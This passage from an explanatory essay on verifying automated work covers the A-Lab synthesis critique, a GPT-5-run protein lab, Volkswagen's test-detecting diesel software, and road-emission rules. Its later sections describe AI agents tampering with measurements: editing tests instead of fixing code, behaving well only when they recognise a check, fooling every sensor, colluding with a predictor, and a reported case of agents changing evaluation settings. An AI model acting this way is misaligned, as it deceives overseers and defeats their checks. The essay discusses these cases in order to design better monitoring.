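Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, went through all 43 compounds, including the two that people had finished. In seven of the samples, the target made up less than half of the powder. Among the other 36, they found these problems:

| Problem | Compounds affected |
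|---|---|
| Fit too poor to support the conclusion | 18 |
| Structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| No evidence that the atoms are ordered as predicted | 24 |
| Compound already reported | 3 |

Some compounds had more than one problem, and only the calcium iron phosphate had no serious fault in its analysis.

The most common problem concerned how atoms were ordered in the crystal. In the predicted structure of Mg₃NiO₄, magnesium and nickel atoms occupy separate, regularly repeating positions. In a disordered crystal of the same composition, the two metals share one set of positions at random. The ordered structure should produce a diffraction peak at 21.1°, but the measured pattern had none there.

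The spacing in the crystal also matched a disordered mixture. It shrinks steadily from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide, and this sample measured 4.203. The share of nickel was therefore about

(4.214 − 4.203) ÷ (4.214 − 4.172) ≈ 0.26,

or one metal atom in four, as the recipe intended. The powder had the right composition, but chemists had known this kind of mixture for decades.

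The Materials Project contains only ordered structures because standard calculations can't easily handle an atomic site that is three-quarters magnesium. A known disordered material can therefore look like an undiscovered ordered one. Susan Latturner, a chemist at Florida State University, told Chemistry World (2024) that this is less of a problem for molecular compounds, because changing their composition usually changes the whole crystal structure in an obvious way.

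For some targets, the X-ray scan couldn't show whether the compound was ordered or disordered. Tin and antimony, with 50 and 51 electrons, scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordered and disordered versions of a lead–tin–antimony oxide have nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues preferred the disordered version, which was already known. For MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄, the peak that would have shown ordering is at 9.3°, but the A-Lab's scans began at 10°. Starting at 8° would have added about 11 seconds at the same scanning speed.

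Other samples may not have finished reacting. The A-Lab's fit for Ba₂ZrSnO₆ left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues could account for them with leftover starting materials and two known compounds, which made up 44% and 21% of the powder.

They accepted that the A-Lab had made three of its targets, but other chemists had reported all three between 2021 and 2023. By their count, the success rate was 3 in 58, or 5%, with no discoveries.

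They reconstructed the data from published graphs and don't claim that their own fits are definitive. They also didn't make or measure any samples. For the tin–antimony oxide, the known structure is the simpler explanation, but the scan doesn't rule out the ordered one.

### The reply and the correction

Gerbrand Ceder, one of the A-Lab's leaders, responded in December 2023 with more data that he said confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he agreed that a person could produce better fits, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. That is a reasonable aim, but the laboratory's performance includes its mistakes in reading the patterns.

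A preprint of the critique, *Challenges in high-throughput inorganic material prediction and autonomous synthesis* (2024), appeared on 8 January 2024, 40 days after the *Nature* paper. The formal correction, *Author Correction*, took more than two years. In it, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "novel" meant new to the prediction platform and not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. After refitting the patterns by hand, they confirmed 36 of the other 40 compounds and called four inconclusive. Reviewers assessed this new analysis.

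The original paper said that, to its authors' knowledge, nobody had reported making 52 of the 58 targets. The corrected supplement lists earlier reports of the same or closely related materials for 38 of 42 compounds, counting the four inconclusive ones and the two that people finished.

The two groups still disagree about what counts as success. The corrected paper counts a disordered version of a target as a success, but Leeman and colleagues object that order can change a material's magnetic and electrical properties. For Mg₃NiO₄, the disagreement is mostly over definitions, since both groups used a disordered structure to explain the pattern.

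The manual analysis is much better evidence than the automated fits because it tested whether known substances could explain each pattern without the target. However, the same team did the analysis, and they used the original scans. The 36 is best understood as the number of target compositions the A-Lab probably made, often alongside other products, not as a number of discoveries.

### Who interpreted the measurement

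Nobody disputed the physical measurements. Leeman and colleagues used the same X-ray patterns to reach a different conclusion. The weakness was that the system that chose the recipe also interpreted the scan.

The fitting program provided little independent checking. It could adjust the amounts and atomic spacing of the substances the neural network had identified, but could not replace them with others. When a fit was poor, researchers stepped in. For some targets they tried a disordered version, which improved the fit but should also have prompted them to ask whether they had made a known material.

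A wrong interpretation could also affect later experiments. A false success ended the search for a target, and the A-Lab stored the reactions it inferred so that it could skip recipes whose outcome it could predict. One stored reaction produces KMn₃O₆. Leeman and colleagues argue that the powder identified as this compound was probably one or more known potassium manganese oxides. If they are right, the A-Lab saved a false result for later use, much as the bookkeeping models carried one month's errors into the next.

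### Checks that could have caught the errors

The costs below are rough estimates for one sample at a university with access to the equipment.

| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Cost and delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside chemist refits the scan | Unexplained peaks, known substances that fit as well | Anything the scan can't distinguish | A few hours of work, results within days |
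| Elemental analysis in an electron microscope | Lost ingredients, grains with the wrong composition | Whether atoms are ordered | A few hundred dollars, a few days |
| Neutron diffraction | Order among some elements that look alike to X-rays | Small amounts of impurities | Often thousands of dollars of instrument time, months of waiting |
| Reference samples | Whether the software mistakes a known powder for a new one | Errors that the references don't provoke | An extra scan and some preparation, same day |

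An outside chemist could have revealed the main problem quickly. If 24 of the 36 compounds lacked evidence of order, the chance that three picked at random would all have been free of this fault is

(12 × 11 × 10) ÷ (36 × 35 × 34) ≈ 3%.

Spending a day or two on three samples would therefore probably have stopped the team from announcing 41 new materials. Having an expert check every sample would be much slower, and Leeman and colleagues warn that a robot laboratory may be no faster than a traditional one if it has to wait for human analysis.

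Szymanski and colleagues used elemental analysis on one failed sample, a calcium chromium phosphate. The ratio of phosphorus to metal was 0.37 instead of the 0.66 expected from the ingredients, which meant that much of the phosphate had evaporated. An average over the whole sample can't show whether the powders reacted, because unreacted powders contain the same atoms as the finished compound. The elements have to be measured in individual grains under the microscope.

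A technician could test the software directly by including unlabelled reference samples, such as an unheated mixture of the starting powders or a disordered material from an earlier study. The A-Lab's developers had tested the fitting program on three samples of a mixture of two known compounds, and it estimated the proportions well. That was easier than recognising that a predicted compound was absent.

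### Robot laboratories since the A-Lab

Some newer laboratories routinely make such checks. The mobile robots in *Autonomous mobile robots for exploratory synthetic chemistry* take samples to instruments that include a nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which gives information about how atoms are connected, and a mass spectrometer, which measures the masses of molecules. Both instruments can still receive a bad sample, but they are unlikely to produce the same error when measuring it.

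In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported on a laboratory in which a language model designed the experiments. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe how GPT-5 looked for a cheaper way to make protein from the contents of broken-open bacteria. The test protein glows green, so an instrument could measure how much each mixture produced.

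GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells, and Ginkgo's robots filled, incubated and measured them. Each plate held 78 different mixtures in four copies, which left 72 wells for controls and purified protein of known concentration. Software used the purified protein to convert brightness into grams per litre. Other software rejected designs that broke the layout rules, so GPT-5 couldn't leave out the controls or the copies. GPT-5 then interpreted the results, wrote notebook entries and designed the next round.

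In the first round, the copies revealed that yields from supposedly identical wells varied by more than 40% on some plates. GPT-5 pointed this out in its notes. Staff diluted some ingredients and changed others so the robots could dispense them more accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%.

After six rounds, the cheapest mixture cost $422 per gram of protein, 40% less than the $698 for the best published recipe. It produced 27% more protein per litre and cost about 23% less per litre, so roughly half of the saving per gram came from the cheaper mixture and half from the higher yield.

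People at Ginkgo repeated the best mixtures by hand in 2-millilitre tubes, and the $422 figure comes from those tests. The repeats mattered because the mixtures ranked differently in tubes than in the small wells. The cheapest had the lowest yield of the six finalists in the wells, at 0.29 grams per litre, but tied for the highest in tubes, at 3.04. Smith and colleagues attribute such differences largely to oxygen supply.

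This result depends much less on the AI's interpretation than the A-Lab's did. If GPT-5 was wrong about why an ingredient helped, its next mixture might produce less protein, and the instrument would show the drop. But the measurement covers only one protein, so it doesn't show that the recipe is cheaper for others. An ingredient that changed the protein's brightness could also distort the reading, unless the reference wells contained it too.

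GPT-5's share of the improvement is harder to establish. Before the fourth round, staff changed the DNA and improved the preparation of the bacterial extract. They also gave GPT-5 web access and the paper with the $698 recipe, and performance then jumped. The $698 comes from the other group's published figures. Running the old recipe beside the new one, with the same extract and DNA, would separate the effect of the mixture from that of better materials.

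The published counts of experiments disagree. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 mixtures, while OpenAI announced 580 plates and more than 36,000 mixtures. The paper's own figures for the six rounds add up to 480 plates but 28,008 mixtures. These differences don't change the cost measured in the tubes, but a list of every plate, with the reason for any exclusion, could explain them.

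*Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026) notes that robots in most self-driving laboratories handle samples without detecting errors in real time, and proposes inspection with cameras and an AI model. This could catch a misplaced vial but wouldn't identify the powder inside.

Outside laboratories can now test the protein result because Ginkgo Bioworks sells the improved mixture. A buyer could make the same protein with both recipes and measure the yield on its own instrument, using a purified standard from another supplier.

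## Diesel cars that behaved differently under test

A machine run by software can behave differently during a test, unlike a protein, whose brightness doesn't depend on whether a buyer is measuring it. For years, Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limit on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory and exceeded it on the road. In 2013, researchers measured the difference with portable instruments. AI developers have a similar problem when an agent can recognise a check or interfere with the instruments used for it.

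### Three cars in California

The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, wanted to use cars sold in the United States to show European lawmakers that diesel cars could run with low emissions. It paid West Virginia University about $69,000 to test a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW, as Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016) recount in *The VW Story and Its Impact on Future In-use Emissions Compliance*.

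*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The team rented two of the cars, got the Passat from a private owner and checked all three for fault codes. A portable instrument sampled the exhaust as the team drove the cars on five routes in and around Los Angeles, San Diego and San Francisco, and the Passat for nearly 4,000 km more between Los Angeles and Seattle. California's air regulator tested the two Volkswagens in its laboratory, where a car runs on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds.

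The legal limit was 0.043 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre. These are the averages, in the same unit:

| Test | Jetta | Passat | BMW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | 0.022 | 0.016 | not tested |
| Los Angeles highway | 0.614 | 0.344 | 0.048 |
| Los Angeles city | 0.989 | 0.809 | 0.070 |
| Hills near Los Angeles | 1.505 | 0.671 | 0.409 |
| San Diego city | 1.480 | 0.675 | not tested |
| San Francisco city | not tested | 0.815 | 0.053 |

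Both Volkswagens were well below the emissions limit in the laboratory, but on the road the Jetta emitted 14 to 35 times the limit and the Passat 8 to 19 times.

The Los Angeles city route is the best comparison with the laboratory test because it closely follows the streets on which regulators originally based that test. The Jetta emitted 45 times as much there as in the laboratory, and the Passat about 50 times as much. The cars averaged 24 km/h in traffic, compared with 34 km/h in the laboratory, but that difference is small next to a 45-fold increase in emissions.

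When the portable instrument measured the Passat in the laboratory alongside the permanent equipment, it read 0.015 and the permanent equipment read 0.018, so the instrument wasn't the cause. Cold engines usually raise emissions, but the road tests began with warm engines and the laboratory test included a cold start. The Volkswagens carried about 10% more weight on the road than the laboratory test assumed, and the Jetta's emissions rose by 19 to 97% on runs in which it cleaned its soot filter, one of them in rush-hour traffic, but these effects are far too small to explain the readings.

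Thompson and colleagues suggested that the Passat's catalyst might be too small, or that the car might be saving the fluid its exhaust system uses to break down nitrogen oxides. They did not accuse anyone of cheating, and even took the good laboratory results as further confirmation that both Volkswagens were "operating as intended". The Passat's results also varied. Its emissions averaged six times the limit on the long trip but were below the limit on some flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

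The team published its report in May 2014. Volkswagen announced a voluntary recall that December, and its engineers admitted the deception to California's regulator on 3 September 2015. According to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the engine software recognised the official test and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had this software. In 2017 Volkswagen agreed to plead guilty to three felonies and pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties.

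### Why good instruments gave the wrong answer

The laboratory's instruments correctly measured what came out of the tailpipe. They also had the independence that earlier cases lacked, since they shared no data or sensors with the car and its software could not alter their readings. A second laboratory with better equipment would have measured the same low emissions.

Regulators wrongly assumed that the car would behave the same way after the test. The test cycle covers about 18 km, while the limit applies over a useful life of 193,000 km, so they were judging the car by less than 0.01% of its driving. A sample that small can be enough if the car always behaves the same way, but it is worthless as evidence about the rest of the driving if the software can detect the test. Like a bookkeeping agent that forces a match, the software passed the check without doing the work the check was meant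 to verify.

A gap between road and laboratory results can have causes other than deception. The BMW emitted nearly ten times the limit in the hills, where steep climbs strain any engine, but stayed close to the limit elsewhere. In July 2026 the High Court in London rejected most of the claims that Mercedes, Ford, Peugeot-Citroën, Renault and Nissan had fitted illegal devices to diesel cars. According to Teknisk Ukeblad's Norwegian report, *Bilprodusenter vant første runde i stor diesel-rettssak*, the court examined 20 sample cars in litigation involving about 1.6 million claimants. The court did find some faults with the manufacturers' conduct. In October it refused the claimants permission to appeal, according to Claims Journal's *UK Court Refuses Permission to Appeal in Diesel Emissions Suits Against Carmakers* (2026). A road test can show that a car pollutes too much, but finding out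 why requires examining its software and engineering.

### Testing on the road

A week after publicly accusing Volkswagen, EPA told carmakers in a letter, *EPA Conducted Confirmatory Testing* (Bunker, 2015), to expect extra tests under conditions that might reasonably occur in normal use. EPA didn't specify the conditions, so manufacturers could no longer prepare for a single known sequence of speeds.

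European regulators had begun work on road tests before the scandal. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2016/427* (2016) dates their working group to January 2011. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test with portable instruments as well as a laboratory test before going on sale. DieselNet's *EU*, a guide to these rules, gives the maximum permitted on the road as

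road limit = conformity factor × laboratory limit.

The factor works like the tolerance on the dock scale. For a diesel car with a laboratory limit of 80 milligrams per kilometre, it gives these road limits:

| Stage | Factor | Road limit |
|---|---|---|
| From 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| From 2020 | 1.43 | 114 mg/km |
| From 2023 | 1.10 | 88 mg/km |

A car must stay within the limit over both the whole trip and the urban part, so clean motorway driving can't offset dirty city driving. Manufacturers must also show that cars still comply in use, for up to five years or 100,000 km.

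The first factor was much larger than measurement error required. By 2021, European Commission scientists estimated that a margin of 23% would cover the uncertainty of the portable instruments. The 2016 regulation mentions giving manufacturers time to adapt. The European Parliament wanted to end the allowance in 2022, while national governments argued that the instruments were still too inaccurate.

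The results improved greatly, even with a generous allowance. *Real Driving Emissions testing* (2023), by the same scientists at the Joint Research Centre, covers 117 petrol and diesel cars tested on the road since 2015. Diesel cars approved under the old rules emitted up to several grams per kilometre, but all of the roughly 90 cars approved under the new rules met the road limits. The centre's report on its 2023 tests, *European Market Surveillance of Pollutant Emissions from Internal Combustion Engine Vehicles*, also records no violations in standard laboratory and road tests.

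None of the 90 cars failed. If they had been a random sample, this would mean, with 95% confidence, that fewer than about 3% of such cars fail. But the centre chose models by technology, sales and manufacturer, so the figure is only a rough guide. The result also holds only within the range of temperatures, altitudes and driving styles that the rules specify. Manufacturers know that range in advance, as they knew the laboratory test, but the range is far wider, and it is much harder to tune a car for it without making the car cleaner.

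### When every measurement is positive and the outcome is bad

Volkswagen's software changed the car's behaviour without altering the instruments. An AI agent might instead interfere with the measurements. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to detect this. It defines measurement tampering as manipulating several measurements to make it look as if a good outcome has occurred when it hasn't. For example, a model trained to write code might alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

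They divided their data into *trusted* and *untrusted* examples. In the trusted examples, people understand the actions well enough to rule out tampering, so the measurements match the truth. In the untrusted examples, tampering sometimes happens and nobody knows when. An example whose measurements are all positive is a *real positive* if the outcome occurred and a *fake positive* if it didn't. A detector has to tell these two apart without having seen any labelled fakes.

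Asking a language model whether the outcome occurred would have worked on some of these examples. Roger and colleagues did not use this method because they were preparing for cases in which a model has information its supervisors lack. In those cases, a model trained on human writing might answer with what people would believe instead of what it had worked out.

They built four datasets:

| Dataset | Desired outcome | Measurements | How detection did |
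|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | A simulated diamond is still in its vault after a program runs | Three properties of the vault's contents | Four techniques clearly beat simple methods |
| Generated stories | An AI in a story meets a profit target | Three inquiries by an auditor, including a call to the bank | Best technique beat simple methods but was far from perfect |
| Text properties | A text meets a certain condition | Three questions about an edited version | Better than simple methods, well short of the ceiling |
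| Function correctness | A program does what its description asks | Results of its tests | No real gain over simple methods |

The "ceiling" is the score of a detector trained on the true answers, which would be unavailable in practice. In the vault dataset, 40% of the untrusted training examples were real positives and 10% were fake positives, so anyone who trusted the measurements would have been wrong about one positive in five.

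The most promising technique used examples of failed tampering. Roger and colleagues first trained a language model to predict the measurements. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activity as input, to recognise when the measurements contradicted each other. Such contradictions suggest that something interfered with one measurement and not another. The researchers hoped the probe would also respond when the interference had succeeded completely and left no contradiction.

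It's hard to say how well this worked even on the vault, because the paper states in one place that four techniques came close to the ceiling and in another that none did. The failures on the last two datasets are also ambiguous. A program can pass one test and fail another because of an innocent mistake, so contradictory results there don't indicate tampering. The models also predicted the measurements less accurately on those datasets, and a probe can't find information that the model never computed.

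The stories have a different weakness. GPT-4 wrote them, predicted what the auditor would find and decided whether the money was really in the account, so one misunderstanding by GPT-4 could affect both the measurements and the supposed truth.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because the models were tiny by current standards (350 million to 7 billion parameters) and no AI was trying to evade the detectors. AI agents have since interfered with real evaluations. According to OpenAI, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), some of the company's agents changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

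*Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024) proposes a check for the radiation detectors that arms inspectors use. The inspector runs the detector at many randomly chosen combinations of settings and keeps the results as a signature. If a later run gives a different signature, someone may have altered the equipment. The method caught the tampering attempts the researchers tested it on. *Inter-detector differential fuzz testing for tamper detection in gamma spectrometers* (2026) extends the method to compare two detectors of the same type. This is harder because manufacturing and wear cause differences even between detectors that nobody has tampered with.

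### What makes a check hard to evade

Unannounced checks help because a system can't save its good behaviour for them. Suppose an agent at the warehouse's receiving dock skips some of its counts and would misreport 20 of the 1,000 deliveries in a month. It counts properly whenever it recognises that someone is going to weigh the load. If each delivery has a chance p of being weighed, the agent recognises a share r of the weighings, and a weighing always reveals a wrong report, the chance of catching at least one is

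1 − (1 − p(1 − r))²⁰.

| Deliveries weighed | Agent recognises no weighings | Recognises 90% | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | 10% | 0% |
| 10% | 88% | 18% | 0% |
| 50% | over 99.9% | 64% | 0% |

If the agent recognises nine weighings in ten, weighing half of the deliveries is no better than weighing 5% without the agent recognising any. The warehouse would gain more by randomly choosing which deliveries to weigh after the agent has filed its report, when the agent can no longer count more carefully.

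Varying the test conditions makes a test harder to prepare for. Carder and colleagues suggested "surprise" test cycles for cars, or cycles that regulators replace from time to time. Random settings serve the same purpose for radiation detectors. The variation has to resemble ordinary work, though, because an agent may recognize a test from an odd request that no customer would make.

The agent also must not be able to write to the instruments or their records. The Volkswagen case shows this isn't enough, since the cars never had such access and still behaved differently under test.

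A check is also stronger if a false result is nearly as hard to produce as a real one. An agent can forge a weighing ticket in seconds, but an accurate scale reads 480 kg only if something weighing 480 kg is on it. Cheap sand could make up that weight, so someone should open a few boxes too. Roger and colleagues give the example of an AI that runs a power plant and resells electricity it has bought instead of generating it. The sales records would look right, so the owner would also need to compare them with the fuel the plant burned. A carmaker could easily make a car run clean for a 31-minute laboratory test, but making it run clean on any trip a researcher might measure means fitting emission controls that work.

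### Could a capable system defeat any set of sensors?

All of these measures assume that the system can't work out how to produce the right reading on every sensor at once. If the sensors stay the same, a sufficiently capable AI might learn what each one responds to and produce those readings without achieving the outcome they are meant to confirm. Adding a camera or a scale would then only give the AI one more sensor to learn.

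One reply is that tampering must fool every sensor, and a partial failure leaves evidence. Suppose an attempt has a 90% chance of fooling each of three sensors, independently. It fools all three 73% of the time, so after ten attempts there is a 96% chance that at least one sensor has shown the true outcome. But if the chance of fooling each sensor rises to 99.9%, that figure falls to 3%. If all three sensors send their data through one computer that the AI controls, there may be no evidence at all. The reply is therefore weakest against the systems that the objection is about.

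A more ambitious reply is to use the AI's own knowledge. To fool a sensor reliably, the AI must predict what the sensor will show, and a probe might find signs of the deception in that prediction. Roger and colleagues thought this would be easier than extracting arbitrary knowledge from a model, but called their view speculative. Their mixed results don't settle the main question, which is whether a probe trained on cases that people understand still works on cases they don't. Using a detector to train an AI also makes the detector harder to improve, because the AI learns to avoid actions that look suspicious and so produces fewer failed tampering attempts to learn from. Roger and colleagues suggest having people stage partial tampering, or training a separate model to tamper in a safe setting.

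The objection applies only to a fixed set of sensors, and the owner can also change them, for example by sending someone with a different instrument at a random time. For ordinary repeated work, such visits only need to make cheating likely to leave the agent worse off than doing the job, even if they can sometimes be fooled. Tax audits work in roughly the same way.

That reasoning fails when a single action could be catastrophic, because the measurement comes too late. Roger and colleagues propose having an AI predict the measurements before the action and checking the prediction for signs of tampering. They concede that the prediction might fail when it is most needed, for example if the predicting system colludes with the acting system.

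## Which agent tasks come with a check and which do not

A surprise visit to a warehouse works because the inspector can weigh the goods. Many of the jobs that companies now give to agents leave nothing comparable to check. A refund leaves an entry at the bank. But when an agent searches the case law and reports that no court has ruled on a question, the client has only the agent's report to rely on.

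### The earlier cases side by side

The table shows which property let down the main check in each case, and what else people could have used.

| Case | Record people relied on | Where it fell short | A better check within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline refunds | Company database | Coverage: it doesn't show the bank payment | Card processor's record |
| AccountingBench | Bank balance | Independence: the agent chose the items that explained the gap | Item-by-item matching |
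| Starbucks | Camera count | Independence: cafés had no hand count to compare it with | Weekly hand count of five products |
| Thorp | Material balance | Delay: 47 days from the end of a campaign to its figure | Sump samples already on file |
| A320 near Perpignan | Three angle sensors | Independence: two froze together | Weight estimate already on board |
| 2003 blackout | State estimator | Delay: no automatic runs for about an hour and a half | One phone call |
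| A-Lab | X-ray scans | Independence: the system that chose the recipe also read the scan | A day or two of an outside chemist's time |
| Volkswagen diesels | Laboratory test | Coverage: under 0.01% of a car's driving | Road tests of three cars for about $69,000 |

A more precise instrument would have changed little in most of these cases, though Thorp is a partial exception. The better checks also required fairly few resources, although that is easier to see once you know where the fault was. Most of these cases drew attention because something went wrong, so we can't tell from them how often ordinary checks work.

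### Fourteen tasks and their records

The next table applies the same five properties to work that agents do now or may do soon. The entries are rough judgements for an ordinary company, assuming the agent can't edit the record.

| Task | Record | Independence | Not covered | Precision | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refunds | Card processor's settlement report | High | Whether the company owed the refund | To the cent | Days | Very low |
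| Purchasing | Supplier's invoice, bank statement | High | Whether the company needed the goods | To the cent | Days to weeks | Very low |
| Receiving goods | Dock scale, count | High | Damage, expiry dates | A few kg, or one box | Minutes | Low |
| Delivery | Recipient's signature | High, but low for the driver's own photo | Contents of the parcel | One parcel | Hours | Low |
| Machine settings | Gauge readings of finished parts | High if the machine doesn't use the same gauge | Wear on the machine | Often 0.01 mm | Minutes to hours | Low |
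| Chemical synthesis | Spectrum or X-ray scan | Depends on who interprets it | Small impurities, order of the atoms | Varies by method | Days to months | Medium to high |
| Driving | Crash reports, insurance claims | Medium | Near misses, blocked roads | Good for a fleet, poor for one car | Months to years | Medium |
| Energy saving | Electricity meter and a baseline | High for the meter, often low for the baseline | Comfort, wear on equipment | A few percent at best | Weeks to a year | Medium |
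| Emissions reporting | Fuel invoices, chimney monitor | Medium to high | Leaks | Several percent | Hours to a year | Low for invoices, high for monitors |
| Hiring | Later work of the people hired | Medium | Everyone the company rejected | Low | A year or more | High |
| Medical advice | Later tests, the patient's recovery | High | What other advice would have done | Low for one patient | Days to years | High |
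| Legal research | Court database | High | Cases the agent missed | Exact for each citation | Minutes | Low for citations, high for omissions |
| Literature search | Second search, existing bibliography | Depends on shared search tools | Papers that both missed | Moderate | Hours to weeks | Medium |
| Negotiation | Signed contract | High | What the other side would have accepted | Exact for the price | None | Very low |

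Refunds, purchases, incoming goods, deliveries and machine settings are the easiest to check. For most of them, someone else makes a record anyway. Suppliers send invoices because they want to be paid, and customers complain when a refund doesn't arrive. However, these people watch mainly for errors that hurt them. A supplier will soon call about an unpaid bill but may say nothing about one the agent paid twice, so the company has to look for that mistake itself.

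Chemical synthesis, driving, energy saving and emissions all have a physical record, but it is slow to obtain, expensive or incomplete. For example, a plant that burns 1,000 tonnes of natural gas releases roughly 2,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the gas supplier's invoice is a good check on an agent's carbon report, but it doesn't record leaks. If some of the gas escapes through a valve, the calculation still counts it as burned, although unburned methane warms the climate far more than the same weight of carbon dioxide.

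The last five tasks in the table also leave records, some of them exact, but no record shows whether the agent did the job well. A signed contract shows the price to the cent, but not whether the price was good. Nor is there a record of whether a search missed anything or whether another candidate would have done better.

One job often includes some tasks that are easy to check and others that are hard to check. A lawyer can confirm in minutes that the cases in an agent's memo exist, but looking for cases it left out can take days. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* ranks the work people might delegate to robots in four levels, from a single movement to a standing role. A scale can confirm that a robot moved a box, but a robot with a standing role in a warehouse also decides which boxes to move, and a scale can't check that decision.

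### Energy saved by a cooling agent

A meter measures how much electricity a cooling system used. An agent's report usually concerns how much it *saved*, which nobody can meter. The saving depends on a *baseline*, an estimate of what would have happened without the agent's action:

energy saved = baseline − measured use.

Suppose a building's cooling used 100,000 kWh last July and 90,000 kWh this July, after an agent took over. The agent reports a saving of 10%. But the weather also changed. Engineers measure demand for cooling in *degree days*: for each day, they count how far the average outdoor temperature was above a threshold such as 18°C, and add up the results. Last July had 310 degree days and this July had 248. From earlier years, an engineer has worked out that the old controls used about

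38,000 + 200 × degree days

kilowatt-hours a month. This gives 100,000 for last July and 87,600 for this one. The agent therefore used 2,400 kWh *more* than the old controls probably would have, even though the meter reading fell by a tenth.

How far to trust the 87,600 depends on the model behind it. ASHRAE, the American society of heating and cooling engineers, sets accuracy standards for such models in its *Guideline 14*. It uses two measures, which in simplified form are:

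CV(RMSE) = √(average of (measured − predicted)²) ÷ average measured use

NMBE = average of (measured − predicted) ÷ average measured use.

The first is the typical size of an error. In the second, errors in opposite directions cancel, so what remains is bias. For a calibrated simulation of a building, the guideline allows:

| Data | Typical error, CV(RMSE) | Bias, NMBE |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly | up to 15% | up to 5% either way |
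| Hourly | up to 30% | up to 10% either way |

The 30% limit on hourly error matters less than the 10% limit on bias. July has 744 hours, and if the hourly errors were unrelated, an error of 30% in each would shrink to about 1% of the month's total. In practice hot afternoons come in runs, so the errors are related and the total is less certain than that. Bias doesn't shrink when the hours are added up. Even under the stricter 5% limit, the baseline for this July could be anywhere from about 83,200 to 92,000 kWh. The engineer's model could therefore meet the standard even though the agent may have wasted as much as 6,800 kWh or saved as much as 2,000.

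The guideline also limits the uncertainty of the saving itself to half of the reported saving at 68% confidence. A reported saving of 9% could therefore have a standard error of up to 4.5 percentage points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0 to 18%.

An owner can avoid most of these problems by alternating between the old controls and the agent. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of this method by Google, DeepMind and the building-equipment company Trane. At two real facilities, the AI ran the cooling on some days and Trane's existing rule-based controller ran it on others. With weather and cooling demand taken into account, the AI used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

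This design is much stronger than a comparison with last year, because the building, the equipment and the season are the same for both controllers. It also needs few days. If daily use varied by 8% after adjusting for the weather, 45 days under each controller would give a standard error of about 1.7 percentage points, and a 9% saving would be more than five times that. In 2016, DeepMind announced that its software had cut the energy used for cooling at a Google data centre by 40%, and published a graph of a typical test day on which engineers switched the software on and off. Switching makes the effect easy to see, but a single day can't establish a yearly saving.

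Alternating between the agent and the old controls can also skew the comparison. A building stores heat, so an agent that lets the rooms warm up towards midnight uses less energy before the switch and leaves the old controls with more cooling to do the next morning. The owner can leave out the first hours after each switch, and should also record indoor temperatures, since cooling less is an easy way to save energy. A 9% saving over badly tuned rules might be no saving over good ones, and an engineer might have achieved part of it by spending an afternoon retuning the old rules.

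Once the agent runs the cooling every day, the comparison with the old controls ends and the owner again relies on a model, which becomes less accurate as the building changes. Keeping the old controls for one randomly chosen day in ten would preserve the comparison. If the agent really saves 9%, this would cost about 0.9% of the old energy bill.

### Crash and claim records for driverless cars

Driving also needs a baseline, but other people supply it. Human drivers cover billions of miles in the same cities, and police and insurers record many of their crashes.

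The most recent independent comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares human drivers with Waymo's driverless taxis in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. Its crash data come from reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA.

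Company reports and police records cover different kinds of crashes. Until a rule change in 2025, a company had to report a car that scraped its underside on a car-park ramp, but people report few such scrapes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They counted a crash if an airbag had deployed, but not if somebody mentioned pain and then left the scene. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that 22% of 736 crashes passed this test. Of the crashes that passed, 64 involved a Waymo car without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

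Waymo also publishes its own comparison, which covered 271 million miles in five areas by June 2026. The rates below are crashes per million miles, and the two in the top row are from Smart Cities Dive.

| Outcome | Waymo cars | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police-reportable crash (IIHS, 2021–2024) | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |
| Any injury (Waymo) | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle (Waymo) | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
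| Serious injury or death (Waymo) | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The figure in the top row is based on only 64 crashes, so chance alone could put the true value anywhere from about −60% to −76%. The result also varied by city. Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, only 35% below in San Francisco, and 4% above in Austin, where there was little data. The two analyses agree closely on injuries, with IIHS finding 81% fewer injury crashes than among human drivers.

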